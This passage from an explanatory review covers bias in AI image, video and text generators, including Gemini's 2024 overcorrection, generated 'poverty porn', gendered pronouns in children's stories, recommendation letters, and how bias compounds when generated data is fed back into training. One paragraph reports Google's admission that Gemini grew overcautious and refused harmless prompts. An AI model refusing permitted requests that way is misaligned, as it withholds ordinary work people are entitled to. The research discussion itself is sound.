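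*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) compared images from DALL-E 3, Meta's Emu, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade with an even gender split, and more than 110 of 120 cases differed significantly from it. This is a demanding baseline, because a generator that matched the actual workforce for nurses or mechanics would also fail. The count therefore measures how rare an even split is, but not how far the images are from reality.

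There is less evidence on video. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) tested OpenAI's video generator on 17 occupations and seven awards with a history of unequal representation. It measured how strongly the videos were associated with different groups instead of counting people. The associations followed the real demographics of those occupations and awards, and prompts meant to remove bias weakened them. But adding such prompts indiscriminately sometimes shifted harmful associations towards already marginalised groups.

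### How prompt rewriting works

A developer can make an image model's output more varied without retraining the model by rewriting users' prompts before they reach it. Suppose a user types "a photo of a doctor". The product first sends the prompt to a language model instructed to add any details of people's appearance that the user left out. The image model then receives something like "a photo of a South Asian woman in her fifties wearing a white coat". The user sees only the picture, unless the product displays the rewritten prompt.

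This works because an image generator follows explicit details much more reliably than it varies unstated ones. Strong guidance tends to make the doctor more typical when the prompt is vague, but here it helps enforce the description. The mix of people in the output then depends mainly on which details the language model adds.

*Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) tested the idea on recent generators, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. In pictures of people at work, the share of people of colour rose from 25.4% to around 55% with most of the language models, and to 47.5% with Llama. Every job prompt produced at least one picture of the underrepresented gender when Claude rewrote it, but seven still produced none when Llama did. ChatGPT and Claude often did better because they described visible features, which give an image generator more to draw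 than the word "diverse" does.

Rewriting prompts also works only if the language model predicts the bias. The generators drew mostly women for "an emotional person", but the language models did not predict this. They varied the emotion, age and ethnic background instead of the gender, so the gender skew largely remained.

An instruction that makes one image generator's output more diverse can fail in another. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared neutral prompts with prompts that encouraged diversity for a CEO, a nurse, a software engineer, a teacher and an athlete, using five generators, including DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and Grok-2 Image. Some models produced a more varied group, some hardly responded, and others overcorrected, producing pictures that were unrealistically uniform in a new way.

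### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known overcorrection came from Google's Gemini chatbot, which gained an image generator built on the Imagen 2 model in early February 2024. Users soon found that it drew people of colour in historically inaccurate scenes. Gizmodo (2024) reported images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, along with apparent refusals to draw white people. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". Google had paused the feature by 22 February (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, 2024).

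Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because it has users all over the world, and someone who requests a picture of football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range. But this tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

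Raghavan did not say whether the tuning involved hidden additions to prompts, but such additions can easily produce this error. For example, a program that rewrites prompts might assign each person one of four ethnic groups with equal probability. For "a doctor", this evens out the groups shown and gives a varied set of pictures. For "a Viking warrior in the year 900", the same rule skews the pictures relative to history, because about three quarters of the warriors belong to groups that were rare or absent in the real population.

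The mistake could also be offensive, because a picture of a Black soldier in Nazi uniform shows a member of a group the regime persecuted as one of its enforcers. Someone who knows little history might conclude from it that the regime was more inclusive than it was.

Google said that it had not intended Gemini to refuse to create pictures of any group or to create inaccurate ones. It turned off the generation of people and promised extensive testing before turning it back on. Raghavan said that users who request "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog", or who describe a particular cultural or historical setting, should get exactly what they ask for. He could not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results.

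Google's admission and the pictures that users shared show that a deployed correction produced a skew of its own. How often Gemini made these errors is unknown from this evidence, since people are more likely to share a picture of a Black Viking than one of a white Viking.

Six months later, Google's technical report on its next model, *Imagen 3* (August 2024), described one way the company measured variety. For characteristics such as gender, it counted the prompts whose pictures all fell into a single category, and reported fewer than before. That measure would detect a model that draws only male doctors, but an implausibly varied set of Vikings would also score well, so a separate test has to check whether the variety fits the request.

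Researchers have since built such tests. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) has a generator draw the participants in a historical event, with and without an instruction to diversify them, and compares the images with who was really there. The researchers used DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion because Gemini's feature was still off. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) also tested for diversity where it didn't belong. It found that existing methods often reduced one problem, either too little diversity or misplaced diversity, but introduced the other, especially with historical or culturally specific prompts. Rewriting prompts to take the context into account struck a better balance.

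### Pictures of poverty for sale

Stereotyped generated pictures have reached the market in aid and charity work, whereas most of the pictures in these audits were probably never used outside research. Campaigners use the term "poverty porn" for images that sensationalise or objectify people in poverty or crisis to solicit pity. Fairpicture's *Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI* applies the term to generated pictures that imitate documentary photographs. These pictures are cheap and quick to make, and some organisations see them as a way to avoid obtaining consent from real people.

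*Why AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images need to be stopped* (Benest, 2025) describes a large collection of these images and video clips that Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, found for sale. The pictures on stock image sites included skeletal infants, children swimming in rivers of waste and refugees screaming in filthy camps. White volunteers and doctors appeared as rescuers. One caption described a mother and child amid "the chaos of war in Africa", but the picture showed them in front of an intact café.

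Alenichev had seen similar stereotypes in a generator's direct output. *The elephant in the room* (2024), by Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, reports that Midjourney 5.1, given the prompt "doctors help children in Africa", drew an elephant as a doctor supervising children. This single picture, chosen for a commentary, is weak evidence of how often Midjourney made such errors.

The stock sites labelled the pictures as AI-generated. Such labels address deception, but a poster of a starving "African child" can strengthen the association between Africa and hunger whether or not the child exists. Benest says in an opinion piece that it is unclear how much charities use the stock pictures, but that in-house generation is rising.

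A University of East Anglia report, *Artificial Authenticity*, collected 171 generated images from campaigns by 17 organisations, including Amnesty International, Plan International, the World Health Organization and WWF. Poverty was the largest theme, with 51 images, many of them showing children. Nearly 70% of all the images were designed to look like photographs, and 85% had a suitable label.

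These figures document the use of generated images, but they do not measure a skew as defined here. Charities campaign about poverty, and they used distressing photographs of it long before generators existed. Showing that generation makes the problem worse would require comparing these images with real photographs from similar campaigns. The university notes that some organisations use generated images to protect people who have already suffered, so that they do not have to pose for a camera.

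The scale at which anyone can supply such pictures does seem new. A photographer has to travel and get permission to take one photograph of a refugee camp, while someone with an image generator can fill a stock library in an afternoon. The library will then tag every file with the words "Africa", "poverty" and "child", creating the kind of picture-and-caption pairs that image models learn from.

### Talking animals in children's stories

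Text generators assign a gender whenever they write "he" or "she" about a character whose gender the user didn't specify. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) tested this on talking animals, which are common in children's books and have probably received less attention from developers than doctors and nurses. The University of Washington study appeared at a conference in June 2026.

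The researchers had six language models continue a story in up to three sentences. The story began with an animal saying "I must go to the river" and arriving there. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and some versions replaced the river with a farm, a kitchen or a store. With 50 runs for each combination of animal, place and temperature, they collected 23,800 stories. Software then identified the pronouns that referred to the animal. "He" counted as male, "she" as female, and "it", "they" or repeated use of the animal's name as neutral.

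For comparison, the researchers used 1,327 stories that people had written in an earlier survey. The survey used only the river version.

| Writer | Female | Male | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
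| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| All six models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| All six models, river only | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
| People, river only | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

Only 513 of the 23,800 stories had a female animal. Mistral's model wrote nine of them, all about cats. Claude was the only model that made each of the seven animals female at least once.

Finkley and colleagues say that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character, but this compares the models' stories, set in four places, with a survey of people about only one of those places, the river. In the river stories alone, the models wrote female characters about a fifth as often as people did, and they also wrote fewer male characters. But of the animals given a gender, 92% of the models' were male, compared with 75% of people's.

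Neutral language alone cannot account for this. If the models had replaced "he" and "she" with "it" at equal rates, female animals would have made up about 8.7% of the river stories, three times the actual figure. The models most often left birds (96%) and cats (82%) without a gender. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports that these are among the few animals that are female slightly more often than male in published children's books. The models used neutral language most often for the animals that might otherwise have been "she", while two thirds of the dogs and 62% of the bears were still "he".

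The figures for published books come from an earlier project by Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, who examined 300 popular titles. Most of the 13 most common animals in them were usually male, and frogs and wolves were male more than 90% of the time. Cats, ducks and birds were the exceptions. In the later survey, people made every animal male more often than female, so in this respect their stories were more one-sided than the books, and the models' stories were even more so. But Finkley and colleagues compared the models statistically only with the survey, and published books are longer and more carefully edited than three-sentence completions. The survey is also limited because it recruited readers of the online magazine *The Pudding* through its site, social media and email.

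Walsh suggests that developers encourage neutral wording to avoid gender bias and have "basically erased female animal characters" as a result. She calls this a hypothesis, because outsiders can see little of how most of these models were made. The large differences between models suggest that developers' choices matter. GPT-5.1 wrote male characters far more often than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company. Changing the temperature had little effect, as one would expect if tuning had led the models to give one pronoun a very high probability in each context.

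GPT-5.1 called about two thirds of the animals "he". A parent could reasonably argue that "it" is a harmless word for a bear and that no child needs every animal to have a gender, but that would be a good defence only of a model that called all its animals "it".

### Stories and letters about people

A story can also include plenty of women and still give them less to do. In *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) submitted 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. Men tended to get plans, ambitions and futures, while women got emotions, relationships and caring roles. They also found familiar racial narratives. The findings appeared in June 2026 in an opinion article in the South African *Daily Maverick*, and judging whether a character has "a future" takes more interpretation than counting pronouns. The study compares women with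 men in the same set of stories, so labour statistics could not settle whether the portrayals are skewed.

GPT-3, a much older model, showed the same pattern. Finkley and colleagues cite a study by Lucy and Bamman in which it mainly described female characters by their appearance and linked male ones with power. They also cite work by Mickel and colleagues showing that a larger share of women in a model's output does not remove differences in how it describes women and men. A developer who corrected only the share of women could therefore miss this kind of skew.

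Letters of recommendation are an important test of bias because selection committees may read them. According to *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), Wan and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT and Alpaca tended to describe women in *communal* terms, as kind or great to work with, and men in *agentic* terms, as experts or standouts. A review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reports that Kaplan and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5.

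A newer model, ChatGPT-5, did much better in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (2026). Mao, Glenn and colleagues wrote 30 pairs of prompts asking for letters for applicants to orthopaedic surgery training. The prompts in each pair differed only in the name and pronouns (Hannah and "she", or Eric and "he"). They entered the prompts in October 2025 and counted the kinds of words in the letters. Agentic words made up 2.15% of the men's letters and 2.11% of the women's, while communal words made up 0.88% and 0.86%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the letters were about equally long.

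The women's letters did contain more personal pronouns, more words about communication and more auxiliary verbs such as "can". In a second round, where every applicant was named Alex, those differences disappeared, but the women's letters now had more "prosocial" words, such as "loyal" and "dependable". Mao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's letters for women and men differ systematically.

That conclusion looks too strong. Apart from the words that directly state gender, the researchers tested 30 measures in each round. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of 30 should come out significant by chance even if the letters do not differ. None of the four reported differences would pass a strict correction for 30 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.0017, and none appeared in both rounds. Small differences may still exist, because 30 pairs are too few to reliably detect them. The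 researchers also tested just two gendered names and did not choose them to vary race.

The old contrast between the kind woman and the brilliant man did not show up in this test of a more recent model. This result can't be generalized to all letters, because a user may add details that bring a stereotype back, and other models may behave differently.

### Do generators only reflect the world?

People often respond to such audits by saying that a generator learned from the world and shows it as it is. On this view, if most mechanics are men, a picture of a male mechanic is accurate, and critics should complain about the labour market instead.

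Some of the evidence suggests that generators reflect real demographic patterns. Sora's associations followed the real make-up of occupations and award winners. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) gave Midjourney the names of 67 occupations without mentioning gender, and Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of them. US labour figures for 2025 give the share of women in eight of those 11, and women are the majority in all of the eight except newscaster, at 41.1%.

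But a generator that always drew the majority gender in an occupation would still misrepresent reality, because it would leave out everyone else. The Midjourney result doesn't rule this out, since it shows only which gender appeared for an occupation, not how often each would appear over many pictures.

Gupta and Brown do report shares, and many of them contradict the reply. Women are 48% of US scientists in the broad official category, but only 1% to 18% of the scientists in images from the four versions of Stable Diffusion. The category is debatable because it includes psychologists, most of whom are women. But even among physicists, about 20% are women, a higher share than in any version's images of scientists. Women are also 82% of social workers, but were a minority, 22%, in version 2.1's images of them.

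Generated text, by contrast, sometimes over-represents women. In OLMo 3's stories, women held a larger share of most occupations than they do in reality, and Finkley and colleagues cite a study by Spillner in which ChatGPT's stories over-represented women even in some fields dominated by men. The scarcity of female scientists in generated images and the abundance of working women in generated stories are hard to reconcile with the claim that generators merely reflect the world.

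In January 2026, GPT Image 1.5 generated men 64% of the time for the prompt "a person", while Gemini Flash 2.5 Image generated women 99% of the time, so the two models cannot both be reflecting the same population. Both generated almost exclusively white people, although roughly six in ten people live in Asia.

Part of the skew in generators' output may well come from their training data, which is itself lopsided. Balestri cites a 2024 study by Guilbeault and colleagues that found stronger gender bias in online images than in the accompanying text, on sites including Google and Wikipedia. A model that copied those images perfectly would still misrepresent the workforce. Gupta and Brown call the difference between the generated pictures and the workforce an "amplification gap", but they did not compare the pictures with the training data, so they cannot say how much of the difference the models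 added.

This version of the reply is about where the skew came from, and no longer claims that the pictures are accurate. It also omits the developer's role. Google deliberately tuned Gemini to depart from the patterns in its data, at first too bluntly, and then promised more testing. Nor can a labour market explain the skew in the stories about talking animals. About half of real bears are female, but the six models wrote "she" only eight times in 3,400 stories about bears.

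## What happens when generated material returns to training data

People post generated pictures and stories online, crawlers collect them, and developers train new models on the collected data. If each model slightly exaggerates a skew in its training data and the next model learns from its output, the skew could become large over time. How much it grows depends mainly on how much human-made material stays in the training data and how closely each model reproduces what it learns from.

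### How much generated text crawlers collect

Language models learn largely from web text, much of it from Common Crawl, a web archive. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 of the archive's snapshots, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. The study ran detection software on the pages and corrected the results for the software's estimated errors. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

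The growth is uneven across websites, which Visokay and colleagues sorted into six tiers by how many well-connected sites link to them. In the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained such text, compared with 27.5% in the least central tier. The two least central tiers account for almost four fifths of the increase since the end of 2021. They consist mostly of the sites of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, where one would expect to find staff biographies like those in *Bias in Bios*.

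The 24% is a share of pages, not words, and it includes pages that a person wrote and a model only revised. Developers also filter a crawl and mix it with other sources, so the generated share of a finished training set could be quite different. Visokay and colleagues did not measure bias. Their figures show that a developer who crawls the web today will pick up a lot of generated text, but not whether that text makes a model less fair.

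### Losing rare cases by chance

Researchers first worried about model collapse. Earlier work summarised by Proskurina and colleagues, including a 2023 paper by Shumailov and colleagues, found that models trained repeatedly on generated data gradually lost information about rare events in the original data.

Suppose 1% of the nurses' biographies in a training set mention a rare specialism. A model learns this rate perfectly and writes 100 new biographies, which become the only training data for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the specialism, in which case no later model in the chain can learn about it. If three happen to mention it, the successor will learn a rate of 3%, three times the true one, and the rate can shift by chance again in the next round. Larger samples slow this process but do not stop it. Without fresh data, a specialism that starts at 1% eventually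 disappears in 99 chains out of 100, and in the remaining one every biography ends up mentioning it.

Chance alone leaves a group's average share unchanged. A group that makes up 30% of the data disappears in 70% of such chains and takes over in the other 30%, so its average share over many chains stays at 30%. Sharpening pushes every chain toward the majority. At a temperature of 0.5, a 70/30 split reaches 97/3 after two rounds and 99.9/0.1 after three. A remedy for one of these effects may therefore do little about the other.

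### A limit on how far a bias can build up

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) worked out how much bias can accumulate while people keep adding their own data. In their main example, a developer trains a model to tag photos. Some users then tag their new photos by hand, and others accept the model's tags. Each round adds $m$ photos with human tags and $k$ with the model's tags, and the developer retrains the model on everything collected so far.

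Let $\delta$ be the most bias that a model adds to whatever tags it learned from. The total amplification, compared with the original human tags, then stays on average below

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

however many rounds there are. The human tags keep diluting the bias. With 80 human tags for every 20 from the model, only a fifth of the new tags carry the first model's extra $\delta$. The next model adds its own $\delta$ to that fifth, a fifth of the new total comes back, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … approaches 1.25, so the limit is $1.25\delta$. With 20 human tags for every 80 from the model, the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which approaches 5.

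The same reasoning applies when no new human data arrive. In the last two rows of this table, each round is assumed to add as much generated data as there was human data at the start.

| What happens to the data | Largest amplification | If $\delta$ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Old data kept, new data 80% human | $1.25\delta$, over any number of rounds | 2.5 points |
| Old data kept, new data 20% human | $5\delta$, over any number of rounds | 10 points |
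| Old data kept, new data all generated | $3\delta$ after ten rounds, still rising slowly | 6 points |
| Old data discarded, new data all generated | $11\delta$ after ten rounds, still rising | 22 points |

The limit depends on strong assumptions. Only the tags can change, and the photographs must keep coming from the same population. A generator that writes whole biographies changes the people as well as their labels. New human tags must be as good as the original ones, which may not be true if people pick up the model's habits. And $\delta$ must hold for any mix of tags the model might be given, without growing as the dataset grows. The limit also does not cover the bias that was there to begin with. If the first human taggers often called female doctors nurses, a model with a $\delta$ of zero would preserve that mistake indefinitely.

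The size of $\delta$ depends partly on how the model chooses its answers. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of women in healthcare, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the photos to tell them apart. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels them all nurses, which adds 33 percentage points of bias. A model that answers "nurse" two thirds of the time and "doctor" one third adds none, although it makes more mistakes about individual women.

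### The limit in practice

Taori and Hashimoto tested this on three tasks. In one, a model classified small pictures, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half of them.

A task involving people went much worse. The model had to label who was doing what in photographs of everyday activities. In activities where about 70% of the people were labelled female, the first model labelled 90% of them female. With a $\delta$ of about 20 points, the formula allows the share to exceed 100%, so it rules out nothing. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when the model supplied four fifths of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. In activities where most people were men, the labels also drifted towards men. Most of the added bias in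 this experiment came from the first model, before any feedback.

In the third task, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completed sentences. The researchers counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. When the software chose words at random from the model's more likely options, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the calculated limit. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated $\delta$ from the first model alone, which can produce too low a value. A loop can also reduce an undesirable trait. Toxicity held steady with random selection but fell by about three points with the search method, because the search produced milder text than the human originals.

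### Chains without any human data

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, studied the harshest case, in which each new image generator is trained only on the previous one's pictures. They trained the first generator on real pictures and continued the chain for up to 40 generations. At each step they also trained a classifier on the newest pictures, using labels from either a fixed model trained on the real data or the previous classifier in the chain.

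Two of their datasets contained digits in two colours, which stood for a majority and a minority group. Another was CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where the classifier predicted whether annotators had called a face attractive. In the CelebA chain, the smaller of the two gender groups eventually disappeared from the generated faces.

The chain had probably stopped being useful by the time it produced that result. Wyllie and colleagues judged that the generated faces lost their value for training somewhere between the first and the fifth generation, and a developer would be unlikely to release such a model. Collapse also did not always remove the minority. One set of digits turned into shapes resembling an 8 in both colours, so both groups survived, but with equally bad images. It is hard to predict what a collapsing generator will preserve.

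A failure that was harder to notice appeared when the pictures stayed the same and only the labels passed from one classifier to the next. Across 40 generations of classifiers trained on digits, accuracy fell by 10 to 15%, and the differences between the groups grew. Someone who did not know about the chain could easily have missed this, because each classifier seemed almost perfectly accurate and fair when measured against the labels its predecessor had supplied. The decline showed up only in a comparison with the original data.

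Wyllie and colleagues also tested a remedy called STAR, which rebalances the data at every round. To fill a batch of 100 pictures, STAR draws 125, sorts them by group and label into, say, four categories, and takes up to 25 from each. If only ten pictures show minority members with the favourable label, it takes all ten and fills the other 15 places at random from the remaining pictures.

In the chains of classifiers, STAR narrowed the gaps between groups on three of the four datasets. It failed on the fourth, the FairFace photographs, because the first generator had generated too few images of people of most races for STAR to select. When applied to the generators, STAR preserved the balance of groups better on all four datasets, though it could not bring CelebA to equal shares. When a minority is scarce, STAR repeatedly selects the same kinds of pictures, which exposes them to more rounds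 of copying and labelling errors than the majority's pictures. STAR also needs group labels and a target, and the researchers used equal shares only because there was no agreed alternative.

A simpler remedy, training on half real and half generated data, made the decline much slower. But Wyllie and colleagues point out that a model can also damage the supply of real data. If a service works badly for a group, its members may stop using it and contributing data. In Taori and Hashimoto's terms, the $m$ new human examples would no longer come from the original population, so their limit would not apply.

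### Generated pictures among real ones

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, studied a single round of training with different amounts of generated material. They took 2.8 million captioned pictures from the web and used Stable Diffusion to generate a new picture for each caption. Then they replaced 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the real pictures with generated ones and trained a new CLIP model on each mixture.

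Bias grew with the share of generated material only in some tests, although the researchers had expected it to grow. In one test of how well the model found the right picture for a caption, the gap between age groups widened, the gap between women and men narrowed, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed about the same. Around half of the comparisons with this model showed no clear trend.

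The researchers repeated the exercise with two captioning models. They measured how much more the models' captions revealed about a person's skin tone than human captions did, even without any word that named it. For one model, this score rose from 1.1 with only real pictures to 3.1 with only generated ones. For the other, it was 2.2 in both cases. Scores for gender showed no trend in either model.

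Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the real pictures were already very unbalanced, so the generated ones may have added little to the imbalance. The labeled part of the web collection had 3,166 pictures of people with lighter skin and 318 of people with darker skin. Second, Stable Diffusion tended to blur faces in group scenes, and a model cannot learn much about gender or age from a blurred face. If the blurring is why some gaps narrowed, the benefit will disappear as generators get better at faces.

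The prompts may also have mattered. Real captions often mention a man or a woman, which leaves the generator fewer chances to default to one gender. When people type only "a doctor" and post the result, the pictures they add to the web could be more skewed than those in this experiment.

A single round also cannot show what happens when the process repeats. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, ran up to ten rounds, keeping the real images each time and adding output from the latest three generators. The results were just as mixed. With coloured digits, starting with an uneven mix of colours did not make bias grow rapidly. With photographs of objects, classifiers pretrained on another large dataset became less accurate and more uneven faster than those trained from scratch. In a third dataset, the classifiers came to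 rely less on misleading backgrounds. The groups were colours and types of object, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people.

### Keeping some of the human text

In *Bias Amplification* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues tracked political slant through ten generations of GPT-2. They trained the first generation on 1,518 American news articles, drawn equally from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Each generation then wrote the articles used to train the next. They used a separate classifier to label the slant of each article.

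After GPT-2 was trained on the balanced human articles, 53.7% of the articles it wrote leaned right. In the chain without human data, that share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation. The lean began with GPT-2 itself, which had tended towards the right and the centre even before the training. Other studies that Wang and colleagues cite found a left-leaning slant in ChatGPT and Gemini, so there is no reason to expect every model to drift to the right.

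The set-up probably made the drift worse than usual. To make the results reproducible, the researchers had the software always pick the most likely word, which exaggerates the model's existing tendencies more than any other setting. The output also deteriorated badly. Even a sample article from the first model repeats whole sentences several times, and it is unclear what a classifier trained on real news measures in such text.

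Keeping human articles in the training data made a large difference. In one version, the researchers put 10% of the real articles back into the training data at every round. In another, they added the new articles to all the earlier data, a method Gerstgrasser and colleagues introduced in 2024. By the tenth generation, the right-leaning share was 41.9% with the first method and 42.7% with the second, compared with 33.3% in the human articles. Both methods also prevented the collapse in quality.

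Wang and colleagues then started again with centrist articles only. Putting 10% of the real articles back still prevented collapse, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. They count this as a failure to stop bias amplification, but the method seems to have worked as it should, because all the human articles were centrist and the model moved towards them. If each generation merely copied the mixture it received, with about a tenth of it human, the centrist share would reach roughly 90% by the tenth generation, close to the actual result. The same calculation for the balanced articles gives a right-leaning share of about 41%, which is also close to what happened. Human data pulls a model towards whatever that data contains, so adding it is a remedy only if the data is itself acceptable.

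The researchers also looked for the two problems inside the model. Of the 9,216 neurons they examined, 3,243 changed along with slant and 1,033 changed along with text quality. Only 389 neurons were in both sets, which they take as a sign that slant and collapse have different causes. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 364 neurons, so the sets look unrelated. But these correlations do not show that the neurons caused either problem.

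### Five rounds of biographies

Proskurina and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on gender and occupation. The male-nurse figures described at the start come from their larger experiment, which used four series of synthetic data. In two series, the model wrote biographies from examples (the few-shot method). In the other two, about half of the biography text was still human (the seeded method). For each method, one series kept training the same model from round to round, while the other went back to an earlier model each round and trained it on the newest biographies.

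In a fifth series, the control, the researchers repeatedly trained the model on the same human biographies so that they could distinguish the effect of synthetic text from the effect of repeated training.

The table shows the equal opportunity gap averaged over all professions, in percentage points. The average uses squared gaps, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out and large ones count more.

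| Round | Human text only | Seeded, same model | Few-shot, same model | Seeded, restarted | Few-shot, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

All five series start from the same model, which had already trained once on the human biographies. Its gap was 10.3 points before that training and 13.2 after it. The gap was above 13.2 after every round of synthetic text and below 13.2 after every further round of human text. This is fairly good evidence that the synthetic text widened the gap, at least for this model.

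The size of the effect is much less certain. The researchers report only one run of each series, without error bars, and the results for individual professions vary widely from round to round. In the series that rose to 19.4, the gap for physicians rose from 5 points in round 3 to 44 in round 4, then fell to 12 in round 5.

A few professions also dominate the average. In the same series, nurses and attorneys account for about two thirds of the increase in squared gaps. For attorneys, the gap in favour of men grew from 20.5 to 49 points. The model had to choose between "attorney" and "paralegal", so by the end it was mistaking female attorneys for paralegals far more often than male ones. For paralegals, the gap favoured women and grew from 21 to 27 points. Both changes follow the stereotype, as do the model's errors in classifying male nurses as physicians. But synthetic text did not amplify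 every bias. The gap for surgeons shrank from 4.4 points to almost nothing, and the gap for interior designers rose and then fell below its starting level.

Results on other bias tests are less consistent. On SoFA, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different groups, the score in the seeded same-model series doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, the share rose from 57.8% to 61.3% after one round, then fell to 55.6% by the fifth.

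### Does the bias grow unnoticed?

Proskurina and colleagues also conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of a deteriorating model appear, a pattern they call *fairness collapse*. If they are right, a developer who watches only those signs would release a less fair model without knowing it.

One of their two main signs is perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. Lower is better, and in the seeded same-model series it improved from 16.1 to 10.6. The researchers measured it on each round's own training data, though, and generated text tends to be more predictable than human text, so the score can improve because the text became easier to predict. It also improved in the control series, from 16.1 to 12.0, as the model trained repeatedly on the same biographies. Wang and colleagues saw perplexity improve while GPT-2's articles turned into gibberish. A developer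 would learn more from measuring it on human text that the model had never seen.

The other sign is a drop in the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. In the seeded same-model series, the score fell from 42.1% to 32.1%, so a developer who ran the test would have seen a problem. Most of the drop probably came from the repeated training, since the control series fell to 34.6% after one fewer round.

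In the few-shot series that kept the same model, the gap rose to 18.8 points and then returned to 13.5, close to its starting value. Meanwhile, the MMLU score dropped to 24.6%, no better than guessing, and the share of correct professions fell from 80% to 72%. A model that guesses at random treats everyone equally, so a narrowing gap in a failing model is not evidence of fairness. Even then, the model recognised male nurses much less often than female ones.

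The series that restarted each time support the claim better. In the fourth few-shot round, the gap and the model's overall accuracy on professions both peaked for that series, at 19.7 points and 83.4%. The MMLU score had fallen only from 42.1% to 39.4%. A developer who checked only accuracy would have judged this the best model in the series. In all four series, the gap grew by 2.7 to 4.3 points in the first round, while the MMLU score changed by less than two points. So bias can grow before other measures show much of a problem, but the evidence is strongest for the early rounds and for one very small model.

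### What people choose to post

In these experiments, software usually decided what went into the next training set. On the web, people choose which outputs to post, and their choices can limit the damage or change the form it takes. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier study by Alemohammad and colleagues found that selecting the better pictures helped maintain quality over repeated rounds. A 2024 paper by Ferbach and colleagues states a related theoretical result in its title, "Self-consuming generative models with curated data provably optimize human preferences".

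That is good news only if the preferences are harmless. Suppose a generator produces equal numbers of male and female engineers, and people are 1.5 times as likely to post a picture of a man. If the next generator is trained only on the posted pictures and reproduces their gender ratio exactly, the odds of a man are multiplied by 1.5 each round. After five rounds, 88% of the posted pictures show men, entirely because of which pictures people chose to post. If half of each training set is instead kept balanced between men and women, men's share of the training data settles at about 59%.

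These studies did not measure such a preference among people who post pictures, but it is plausible because reward models trained on human judgements scored men's faces higher for male-dominated occupations. Taori and Hashimoto's limit also does not apply to selection, because selection changes which people appear in the data, not just how a model labels them.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models resist bias better. But when their coloured digits started out unevenly mixed, VGG-19, one of the larger classifiers, got worse for some subgroups, while the smaller AlexNet improved. Taori and Hashimoto repeated their GPT-2 experiment with two larger versions and saw the same pattern. All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the experiments don't show how a leading model would respond.

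### From the laboratory to deployed models

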